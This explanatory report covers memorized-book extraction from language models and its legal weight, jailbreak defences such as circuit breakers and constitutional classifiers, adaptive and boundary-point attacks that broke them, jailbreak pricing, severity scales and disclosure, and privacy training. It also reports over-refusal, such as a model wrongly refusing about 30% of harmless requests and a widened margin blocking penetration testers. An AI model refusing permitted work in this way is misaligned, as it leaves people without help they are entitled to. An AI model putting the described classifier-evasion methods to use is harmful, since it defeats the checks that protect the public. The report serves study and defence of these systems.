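More than three quarters of the covered words come from matches of fewer than ten words. Multiplying the share from longer matches by average coverage gives a rough estimate of coverage under a stricter standard. With training on Murakami, matches of 50 words or more make up about 2.7% of an average book (5.6% of 48.5%), and matches of 20 words or more make up about 5.7%. The usual 37-word minimum would give a figure between the two. With training on the same author, the corresponding range is about 0.6% to 1.2%.

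Coverage is much higher for a few books. Matches of at least 50 words cover 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% of both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games* for GPT-4o, and 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* for Gemini. A model couldn't produce matches that long from a summary by luck. So the claim that fine-tuning can extract a large part of some famous books holds, but the maximum is nearer 70% than 90%. Even the averages of 35% and 49% are far too high to describe the typical book in the study.

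Liu and colleagues also added two checks for chance matches. Average coverage was 0.9% between pairs of unrelated books, and 11.1% between each book and the replies that a fine-tuned model had written for an unrelated book. The second figure is nearly a third of the 35.2% they report for training on the same author, and it supports Cooper's point about the volume of text. The true rate of false positives could be higher, because a summary of an unrelated book doesn't supply the right names and events.

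The researchers tested for leakage through the summaries by checking whether excerpts with more revealing summaries were easier to extract. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, with every correlation between −0.09 and 0.09. But they measured extraction by the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper's concern is the short matches that make up most of the coverage. The result is therefore reassuring mainly about the long passages, which Cooper had already accepted.

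The fine-tuned models often reproduced a different part of the book from the one summarized in the prompt. This is better evidence that the long passages come from memory, because a summary of one scene can hardly supply the exact wording of another. Among matches longer than 20 words, it happened 39.9% of the time for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. For Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different prompts produced text from the same excerpt.

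The books, and even the words, that the three models reproduced also overlapped closely. Liu and colleagues plausibly attribute this to shared training data, but false positives would tend to overlap too, because all the models received the same summaries and were scored against the same common phrases. A comparison limited to long matches would be more convincing.

Cooper doesn't discuss the Llama 3.1 405B experiment, but it uses the same five-word measure, so its exact percentages are open to the same objections. The aligned model's lowest coverage is about what chance alone could produce. However, the objections don't explain a verbatim stretch of 2,680 words, or why the same aligned model recovers so much coverage after training on another author's text. Together with the attacks on ChatGPT, these results make a good case that alignment can hide memorized text without removing it. A developer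 who tests only the aligned model could easily conclude that there is nothing to extract.

### Memorization in court

Lawyers have begun to use this kind of evidence. Cooper wrote the criticism partly because current and prospective plaintiffs were asking whether they could cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models do not store copies of the information they learn from. That is hard to accept as a technical description when a model can reproduce a long passage of a novel. But a claimant may need to show more than such reproduction, depending on the legal question.

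In the United States the main question has been fair use, which allows some copying without permission. In two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, courts found that training on copyrighted books can be fair use, within limits. *Extracting books from production language models* notes that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could output substantial copies of their books. The rulings leave open how a court would decide a case with such evidence.

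Fair use depends partly on how the use affects the market for the original. Liu and colleagues, who include the law professor Jane Ginsburg, compare language models with earlier projects that scanned millions of library books. Courts accepted those projects partly because the scanned copies were secure, and called Google's precautions "impressive". On this reasoning, a developer whose safeguards fail might lose part of its fair use defence. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office similarly gave weight to whether safeguards limit what users can obtain.

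The difficulty of an attack matters as much as the amount of text it recovers. Gemini and Grok continued *Harry Potter* on request, which is stronger evidence that chatbots replace books than Claude's output, which took 258 attempts to get. The fine-tuning experiments are weaker evidence of this because they require money, some skill and a copy of the book, but they are more useful for showing what the weights contain.

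Evidence of memorization also doesn't show where the developer got the text. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest matches from each book. On average, 61% of the matches were missing from the collections, as were about 90% of those longer than 150 words. They found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. They call this strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models trained on complete pirated copies. But when they ignored differences in capitals and punctuation, only 26% of the matches were missing, and about 13% of the longest ones. Most of the matched text was therefore on the web in some form, and the rest might be on pages outside the two collections.

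Another legal question is whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it. This could matter even if no user extracts the text, particularly when a developer trains a model in one country and offers it in another. For example, a British court may have no power over copying in the United States, but it could hear a claim about a copy available in Britain. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (November 2025), the High Court in London found no infringement of this kind because the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues think the court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights contained copies.

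A German court reached the opposite conclusion about language models in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by Germany's music rights society. It found that both the memorized works in a model's weights and the text users get from it can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal in January 2026. If it stands, a developer could infringe copyright in Germany even if a filter stops every memorized passage from reaching users.

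## How well do defences against jailbreaks hold?

A filter that keeps memorized passages from users leaves the model unchanged. Developers also use filters against jailbreaks, and they train models to refuse more reliably. In *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, considers it an open question whether such training can be robust. It reports that developers typically layer several defences.

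### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds attacks to the training data. For a language model, the aim is to find weights θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ].

Here x is a harmful request, a(x) is the same request after an attack, A is the set of attacks the developer wants to resist, and L is large when the model is likely to comply. The inner maximum selects the most damaging attack on each request, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to resist it. The developer also has to train on harmless requests, because otherwise a model could minimise the loss by refusing everything.

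Suppose a model complies with a request 10% of the time when it is framed as role-play, 2% when it is encoded and 60% when it is placed inside a story. Training on all three equally would reduce the average compliance rate, which is 24%. Adversarial training starts with the story, where compliance is highest. If that lowers the story's rate to 5%, role-play becomes the worst case and is trained on next.

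Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, because there are far too many possible prompts. The developer uses the strongest attack â that a search can find, and

L(θ, â(x)) ≤ max over a in A of L(θ, a(x)).

Adversarial training reduces the loss on the attacks found by its search, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. That bound can fall almost to zero while an attack that the search missed still works. Searching over tokens is also slow, and the developer has to repeat the search as the weights change. Some researchers instead perturb the model's activations, which, like pixels, can be adjusted continuously. But a perturbation may not correspond to anything a user could type.

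### Circuit breakers

There are countless ways to ask for a weapon recipe, but the recipes themselves have much in common. Circuit breakers, a method that Andy Zou and others published in 2024, therefore target the harmful reply instead of the prompt. Training minimizes

α × max(0, cos(h′(x₁), h(x₁))) + β × ‖h′(x₂) − h(x₂)‖,

where h gives the original model's activations, h′ gives those of the model in training, x₁ is text with a harmful reply, x₂ is harmless text, and α and β set the balance. The first term reaches zero when the new activations are perpendicular to the old ones, so the model loses the internal state from which it would have continued the harmful reply. The second term penalizes any change on harmless text. If a jailbreak gets past the refusal, the model tends to produce nonsense.

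This addresses shallow alignment directly, since the protection doesn't rely on the first few tokens. But its coverage depends on the harmful replies used in training, and an attacker may find a prompt that elicits the same information through activations the training didn't cover.

### Reasoning about the rules

A model can also learn to consult its developer's rules before it answers. In OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, a model with the written rules in its prompt reasons about how they apply to each request. OpenAI then trains on this reasoning with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model learns to recall them. Finally, it trains the model with reinforcement learning, using a judge that is given the rules.

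More reasoning generally makes models harder to jailbreak, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026), FAR.AI's technical report on its tests of commercial models. The model has more chance to notice a deceptive framing, and a separate monitor has more text to inspect. But an attacker who can write part of the reasoning can forge its conclusion, as in the attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with prewritten openings. A company that hosts its model can block users from writing in the reasoning, but it can't do this for a model that people download and run themselves.

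### Classifiers on prompts and replies

When a separate classifier checks the exchange, the attacker must get the model to produce something harmful without the classifier flagging it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, first published in early 2025, are the best-documented example.

The "constitution" is a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Language models use it to generate example prompts and replies, then translate and reword them and disguise some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trained one classifier on the prompts and another on the replies. The second classifies the reply again after every token, so it can stop a reply partway through. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the list and generate new training data.

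Anthropic reported that its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, the main result, which Kumari cites in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to jailbreaks. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

The strongest red-team result and the low rate of refusing harmless requests come from different versions of the system. In the first human test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for one jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions, with up to $15,000 on offer. Nobody succeeded, but that prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then put a different version online for a week in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, and one of them used a universal jailbreak,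 a single method that works on many harmful requests.

The 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, corrects a weakness in the first design, which judged replies in isolation. A reply that uses innocent code words can look harmless unless the classifier also sees the prompt that defines them. The new classifier reads the whole exchange, which costs more, so a cheap first stage decides which exchanges need it. The cost per exchange is

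c₁ + f × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two stages and f is the share of exchanges sent to the second. If the stages cost 1 and 100 units and the first sends on 2% of traffic, the average cost is 3 units instead of 100. Part of the screening uses linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of the model's own activations. The model has to compute these anyway, so reading them costs very little.

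Anthropic reports that the new system uses a fortieth of the compute needed to run the full-exchange classifier on everything, and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak. These are the company's own measurements, but they suggest that the early classifiers' high overhead was not inherent in the method.

OpenAI has adopted a similar design. *GPT-5.6*, the company's safety documentation for its mid-2026 models, describes classifiers that monitor the activations of the two more capable versions, Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply while a second check determines whether to block it.

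Layers of defence help most when they fail on different attacks. If two layers each let through 10% of attacks and their failures are independent, 1% get through both. If the same attacks get past both layers, 10% still get through. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers partly for this reason.

### The cost of refusing too much

Any of these defences can look strong if it blocks enough harmless requests. OpenAI's biology results, from tests of the models without their classifiers, show how much this matters.

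| Model | Safe replies to the most dangerous requests | Harmless requests not wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2, but it wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests in the test. GPT-5.5 avoided most of those refusals and was almost as safe, so the trade-off between safety and wrong refusals isn't fixed. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 is slightly less safe than GPT-5.5, and the company's other layers of defence have to compensate.

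### Why defences looked stronger than they were

Researchers who propose a defence often test it only with attacks designed before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack to it, so an adaptive attack is a fairer test.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) applied this standard to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They included instructions added to the prompt, further training of the model, separate filters, and checks that rely on a secret hidden from the attacker. Circuit breakers were among the 12. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks tuned to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human effort, raised the rate above 90% for most of them. The researchers also ran an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. It drew more than 500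 participants, far fewer people than a popular chatbot attracts, and they collectively broke every defence they faced.

Even an attack that only learns from a model's replies can change how models rank. *aiXamine* (2026) compares models' resistance to fixed jailbreaks and encoded requests with their resistance to PAIR, an attack of this kind. Scores are out of 100, and higher is safer.

| Model | Fixed jailbreaks | Encoded requests | PAIR |
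|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 98.8 | 96.8 | 75 |
| Grok 4.1 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 | 94.9 | 96.2 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99 |

Grok 4.1 scores slightly higher than GPT-5 on both fixed tests but only about half as high on PAIR. The result for Qwen3.5 should be interpreted cautiously, because PAIR dates from 2023 and a developer could have trained against it. Qwen3.5's weights are also public, so an attacker could fine-tune the model instead of searching for a jailbreak prompt.

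Automated attacks have since succeeded against the stronger classifiers. In February 2026, Xander Davies and colleagues described boundary point jailbreaking, a search whose only feedback is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. It produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. But the search triggers many flags, so a provider that monitors accounts over time may stop the attacker before the search finishes. Testing only the finished prompt would not measure that protection.

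### The price of a universal jailbreak

If almost any defence can fail, it is more useful to measure how much effort an attacker needs. FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, tries to do this. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer.

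The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Each combination was first tested on eight harmful requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain.

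| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search, since the two methods ranked the ten pairs of a model (Grok or Gemini) and a domain in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

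Resistance to jailbreaks in one domain is weak evidence of resistance in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four domains. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak on a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects.

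The automated judge probably made the counts too low. When FAR.AI staff labelled 600 replies by hand, they found that the judge had counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. If those errors fell evenly across requests, a combination would have to work on about 98% of them to score 75%. The errors can't explain a gap as large as the one between the two pairs of models, but they may have left some jailbreaks uncounted.

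### What a failed search shows

If 0.3% of combinations were universal jailbreaks for a model, the chance that 1,000 random ones included none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Finding none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only fractions above 0.3%. In a space of 100 million combinations, as many as 300,000 could still work. The result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol shows that such combinations are rare and that random sampling is an inefficient way to find them.

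The study by Timm and colleagues shows even less about other attacks. They excluded any method that adjusts its prompt to the target's responses, because running a separate search for every combination and request would have taken too many resources. They note that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

Human experts have broken models that passed this test. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but the UK's AI Security Institute did. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, even when the model acted as an agent over many turns. The two groups may not have tested the same safeguards, since companies update their safeguards after such reports.

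The evidence on GPT-5.6 is similar but less direct. According to OpenAI documentation cited in *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it blocked those specific attacks before release. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reports that a universal jailbreak got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. It doesn't say when this happened, and the jailbreak may be one of those found before launch. Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, which found no universal jailbreaks in its own test, so he evidently doesn't regard the model as unbreakable.

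OpenAI argues that universal jailbreaks matter most in cybersecurity because a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of steps, and finding a new jailbreak for each step would take much more effort. But a narrower jailbreak can also have large consequences, as Anthropic discovered in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, days after Claude Fable 5's launch, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a more restricted related model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) describes an order, effective immediately, to cut off access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The US government had also asked OpenAI to limit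 GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

A report by researchers at Amazon had prompted the order. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, they had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, supply an exploit. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work and exposed none of the capabilities unique to Mythos. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier against the technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

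The exploit is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description. When Anthropic published details of the classifiers in July, it listed exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. It put finding vulnerabilities that other tools can also find in a lower-risk category, which may cover most of the reported behaviour.

According to the same document, the defences also affect legitimate users. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless but close to the boundary, and it made this "safety margin" wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, are mostly excluded until the company has better ways to verify who they are. Anthropic later found that it could narrow the margin in biology, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes an updated classifier that blocks far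 fewer harmless requests.

### Rating a jailbreak's severity

The suspension exposed the lack of an agreed way to tell a minor jailbreak from a dangerous one. Anthropic's July document therefore proposed a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level several times more serious than the last. It adds up scores for four properties:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
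- how many different offensive tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain it.

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic illustrates the first property with Log4Shell, a software flaw made public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

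In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood, which combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain again limits the rating. The Forum is taking comments on this first version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

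Both scales compare a jailbreak with whatever else is available to attackers, including other AI models. This makes sense for estimating the harm that one jailbreak adds, but it means that weak safeguards at one company can make failures at others look less serious. If one company's model gives dangerous help to anyone who spends $58 on a search, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model adds little and scores low. Both scales also cover only cybersecurity, although developers are at least as worried about biological weapons.

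### How researchers report jailbreaks

A severity scale is of little use if companies never hear about the jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often have no safe way to report them. When they wrote, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological or nuclear subjects, both companies require researchers to apply to a bounty programme and sign a nondisclosure agreement, which can prevent them from warning another company whose model has the same flaw. The companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see, and have a commercial reason to grade them leniently.

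Other developers offer less. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products and says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the latter claim, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

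Both authors have a stake in the matter, since one is a researcher who reports jailbreaks and the other heads an organization that tests models. They accept that there is good reason for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it would help criminals, but they propose a time limit instead of permanent silence. They cite Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 as evidence that this is feasible. The programme requires no nondisclosure agreement, lets researchers tell other affected companies, and allows them to publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. However, it pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity.

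In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to grade reports, alert every affected company and government at once, and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre, although companies are not obliged to respond.

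## Which defences reduce the leakage of training data?

Defences against jailbreaks can make memorized text harder to extract, but they don't remove it from the model's weights. To reduce memorization, a developer has to clean the training data or change how the model trains on it. A filter can then catch some of the memorized text that the model still outputs.

### Removing personal data

A program can find email addresses and phone numbers by their format and delete them before training. Google, for instance, filtered certain personal information out of the training data for its Gemma models. Such filters miss some personal details, especially those with no fixed format. Some applications, such as healthcare, may also need data about individuals.

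Removing one person's details can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and two newer models. In their main experiments, they inserted email addresses from the Enron collection into encyclopedia text, each exactly once. They then prompted the models with 25,000 random snippets of web text and searched the output for the addresses. When they removed some addresses and retrained, the model could memorize others that it had not memorized before. Adding addresses also increased the extraction of other addresses, by as much as 7.5 times.

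Up to a third of the memorized addresses became extractable only after the model had trained further on other text. Shared names seem to be the main trigger. When the researchers removed later training text containing the names in 177 such addresses, only 10 of the addresses became extractable. A developer who deletes one person's data on request therefore needs to test the retrained model for other people's data too, including data from earlier stages of training.

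### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicate passages from the training data should greatly reduce leakage, because models copy repeated text disproportionately often. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate passages with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as passages with only one.

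Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built two tools for this. One finds exact strings of at least 50 tokens that occur in more than one document and deletes the repeats. The other looks for documents that are nearly the same. It represents each document as a set of overlapping five-token sequences and estimates the similarity of two sets A and B as

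J(A, B) = (number of sequences in both) / (number of sequences in either).

If two documents each have 100 sequences and share 80, their Jaccard similarity J is 80/120, or about 0.67. The tool then computes the edit similarity of pairs that are likely to match, and treats them as duplicates if it exceeds 0.8.

The researchers applied the tools to C4, a large collection of web pages. Its creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but one 61-word sentence about wedding design still occurred 61,036 times. The researchers then trained models with 1.5 billion weights on the original collection and on each cleaned version, and generated, without a prompt, 100,000 texts from each model. The table shows how much of the output belonged to 50-token strings copied from the training data.

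| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeated strings removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Cleaning the training data is one of the few defences that greatly reduce leakage with little drawback. It did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and training took less compute because there was less data. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from two of these models and counted the different 400-character strings that matched the training data. The count fell from 1,427,212 for the model trained on the original data to 68,090 for the one trained on cleaned data, a factor of about 20.

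Removing duplicates from the training data helps least with the most heavily copied passages. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that removing exact duplicates reduced the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2% among sequences that originally occurred fewer than 35 times. It did not help with sequences that occurred more than about 100 times, possibly because the deduplication tools missed slightly different copies.

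Slightly different copies of a passage can add to memorization almost as much as exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) wrote 100-token passages, inserted ten copies of each into a book and fine-tuned a model on the books. A membership test then recognized the passages with an AUC of 0.90 when all ten copies were identical, 0.87 when four tokens differed in each altered copy, and 0.68 when 32 differed, compared with 0.59 for a single copy. Four evenly spaced changes are typically enough to break up every shared string of 50 tokens, so a deduplication tool that looks for exact repeats of that length would leave the copies in place.

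Such copies are common in real data. In the Pile, almost 30% of duplicated sequences also had at least one variant that differed by four tokens or fewer. *The mosaic memory of large language models*, a peer-reviewed study published by the same group in January 2026, found that a copy with 10% of its text changed has 60% to 80% of the effect of an exact copy, according to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026). A developer can remove looser matches as well, but this will also delete legitimate text, such as different reports of the same event.

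Even perfect deduplication leaves one copy of everything. Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication is not enough to protect bank passwords or medical records, which they think should never be in training data.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a trained model about any one record. Let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

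Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ were both zero, no record could affect the model, so the model could learn nothing from the data. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). δ allows a small departure from the limit set by ε. Developers usually set δ well below 1/n for n records, because δ = 1/n would allow a procedure that publishes each record with probability 1/n, which exposes one record on average.

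The definition directly limits membership inference. Take S to be all the models for which a test concludes that the record was in the training data. The left side is then the test's true-positive rate and the probability on the right is its false-positive rate:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

Under differential privacy with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen records can recognize at most 0.74% of training records, because e^ε is about 7.39. This limit applies to every possible test, including ones nobody has invented yet.

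The guarantee weakens as ε increases. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, and the formula would allow a rate above 100%. Applying the same definition to the test's negative answers gives a limit of 99.97%, so the guarantee barely limits this test. Actual attacks may succeed far less often than the limit allows, but a developer who counts on that is relying on experiments instead of the proof.

The guarantee also holds whatever is done to the model afterwards, provided the private data is not used again. This property is called post-processing, and defences based on refusals or filters lack it. Someone can jailbreak the model, remove its refusals or fine-tune it on other text without weakening the limit.

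### Training with clipped gradients and noise

The usual training method, DP-SGD, changes how a model learns from each batch of examples. It has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient gᵢ separately for each example i, instead of only the average for the batch.
2. Clip each gradient so that its length is at most C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add random noise.
4. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.

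In symbols, with step size η,

θ ← θ − (η/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + z],

where z is bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of σC for each weight. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, while one of length 0.5 stays the same. However unusual an example is, it can't contribute more than C.

The noise hides individual examples but not common patterns. Suppose σ is 0.61 and C is 1. One example adds at most 1 in any direction, which is comparable to the noise. If 1,000 examples in the batch all push the weights the same way, together they can add 1,000, and the noise has little effect. Private training therefore works best with very large batches. The developer also chooses each batch at random, so an attacker can't tell which steps used a particular record. Each step still leaks a little information, so the developer has to add up the privacy loss across all steps.

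### VaultGemma

Google applied this method to an entire pretraining run. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights, trained on the same 13-trillion-token collection as Gemma 2 27B. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch, and the noise multiplier σ was 0.614. The guarantee for each sequence is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. That δ is roughly one divided by the number of sequences, which is less strict than the usual convention.

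The researchers tested for memorization by running the standard extraction test, with 50-token prompts, on about a million samples of the training data. They found no exact matches and no continuations within 10% of the original, whereas all the ordinary Gemma models they tested had memorized a detectable amount. If the samples were independent, finding none in a million would rule out, with 95% confidence, a memorization rate above about 0.0003%. But the test can miss memorized text, so the mathematical guarantee is better evidence.

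The privacy protection made the model much less capable. The table compares its percentage of correct answers with those of an ordinary Gemma model and the largest GPT-2, released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a described scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

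Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe, so private training may not explain the whole gap. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Google described VaultGemma as the largest model with downloadable weights trained with differential privacy from the start. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still used it as the example of private pretraining in September 2026, comparing it with ordinary models. No clearly larger successor seems to have appeared, which leaves a wide gap between the models with a privacy guarantee and the commercial models people use.

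### The cost to factual knowledge

A developer can save computing power by applying differential privacy only during fine-tuning. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, so it does not protect private text that the model may have memorized in pretraining.

Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. The articles included 124 on AI subjects, mostly ones that had not existed when GPT-J was trained. The researchers asked each model to write the articles from their titles and used another language model to check the individual claims. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the claims about AI subjects were correct. After fine-tuning without privacy, 37.7% were correct. With privacy, the figure was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, so at ε = 8 the model had apparently learned nothing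 useful from the articles.

The model also wrote false statements in place of what it had failed to learn, and often repeated the same ones. The researchers found that private training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. The difference at ε = 16 was not statistically significant for the AI articles, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims in that model's output.

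In experiments that varied how often a fact occurred in the training data, a privately trained model learned only facts that occurred several times. This is roughly what Feldman's theory of rare examples would predict. A training method that keeps a model from memorising a stranger's phone number also makes it hard for the model to learn the date of an obscure battle that only one document mentions.

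### One record or one person?

The main objection to these guarantees is that they protect a single record, but a person's secret may appear in many. In *VaultGemma*, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate record under the guarantee.

If a secret appears in k sequences, the definition applies once for each sequence, so e^ε becomes e^(kε). The table gives the resulting limits for a membership test at ε = 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ.

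| Sequences that contain the secret | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74% |
| 2 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 4 | 99.97% |

When the training data contains four copies of a text, the differential privacy proof no longer offers useful protection, although an attack might still fail in practice. Kandpal and colleagues conclude that developers need to remove duplicates even when they train with differential privacy. Removing duplicates helps, but it doesn't protect a fact that several differently worded documents reveal.

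Private information can be repeated many times, such as a home address that someone has posted on a dozen websites to harass the person who lives there, or a diagnosis that every message in a long email thread quotes. Another reply, that widely repeated information is rarely secret, does not hold in these cases, although it does for facts such as a politician's birthday.

A developer can also protect everything that one person contributed, which is called user-level privacy. D and D′ then differ in all of that person's examples. The software combines these examples into one update before clipping it, so someone with a thousand messages has no more influence than someone with one. However, the same amount of noise interferes more with what the model learns, because there are fewer people than messages. If 10,000 people each wrote 100 messages, clipping by message allows a combined update of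 up to 1,000,000 × C, while clipping by person allows only 10,000 × C.

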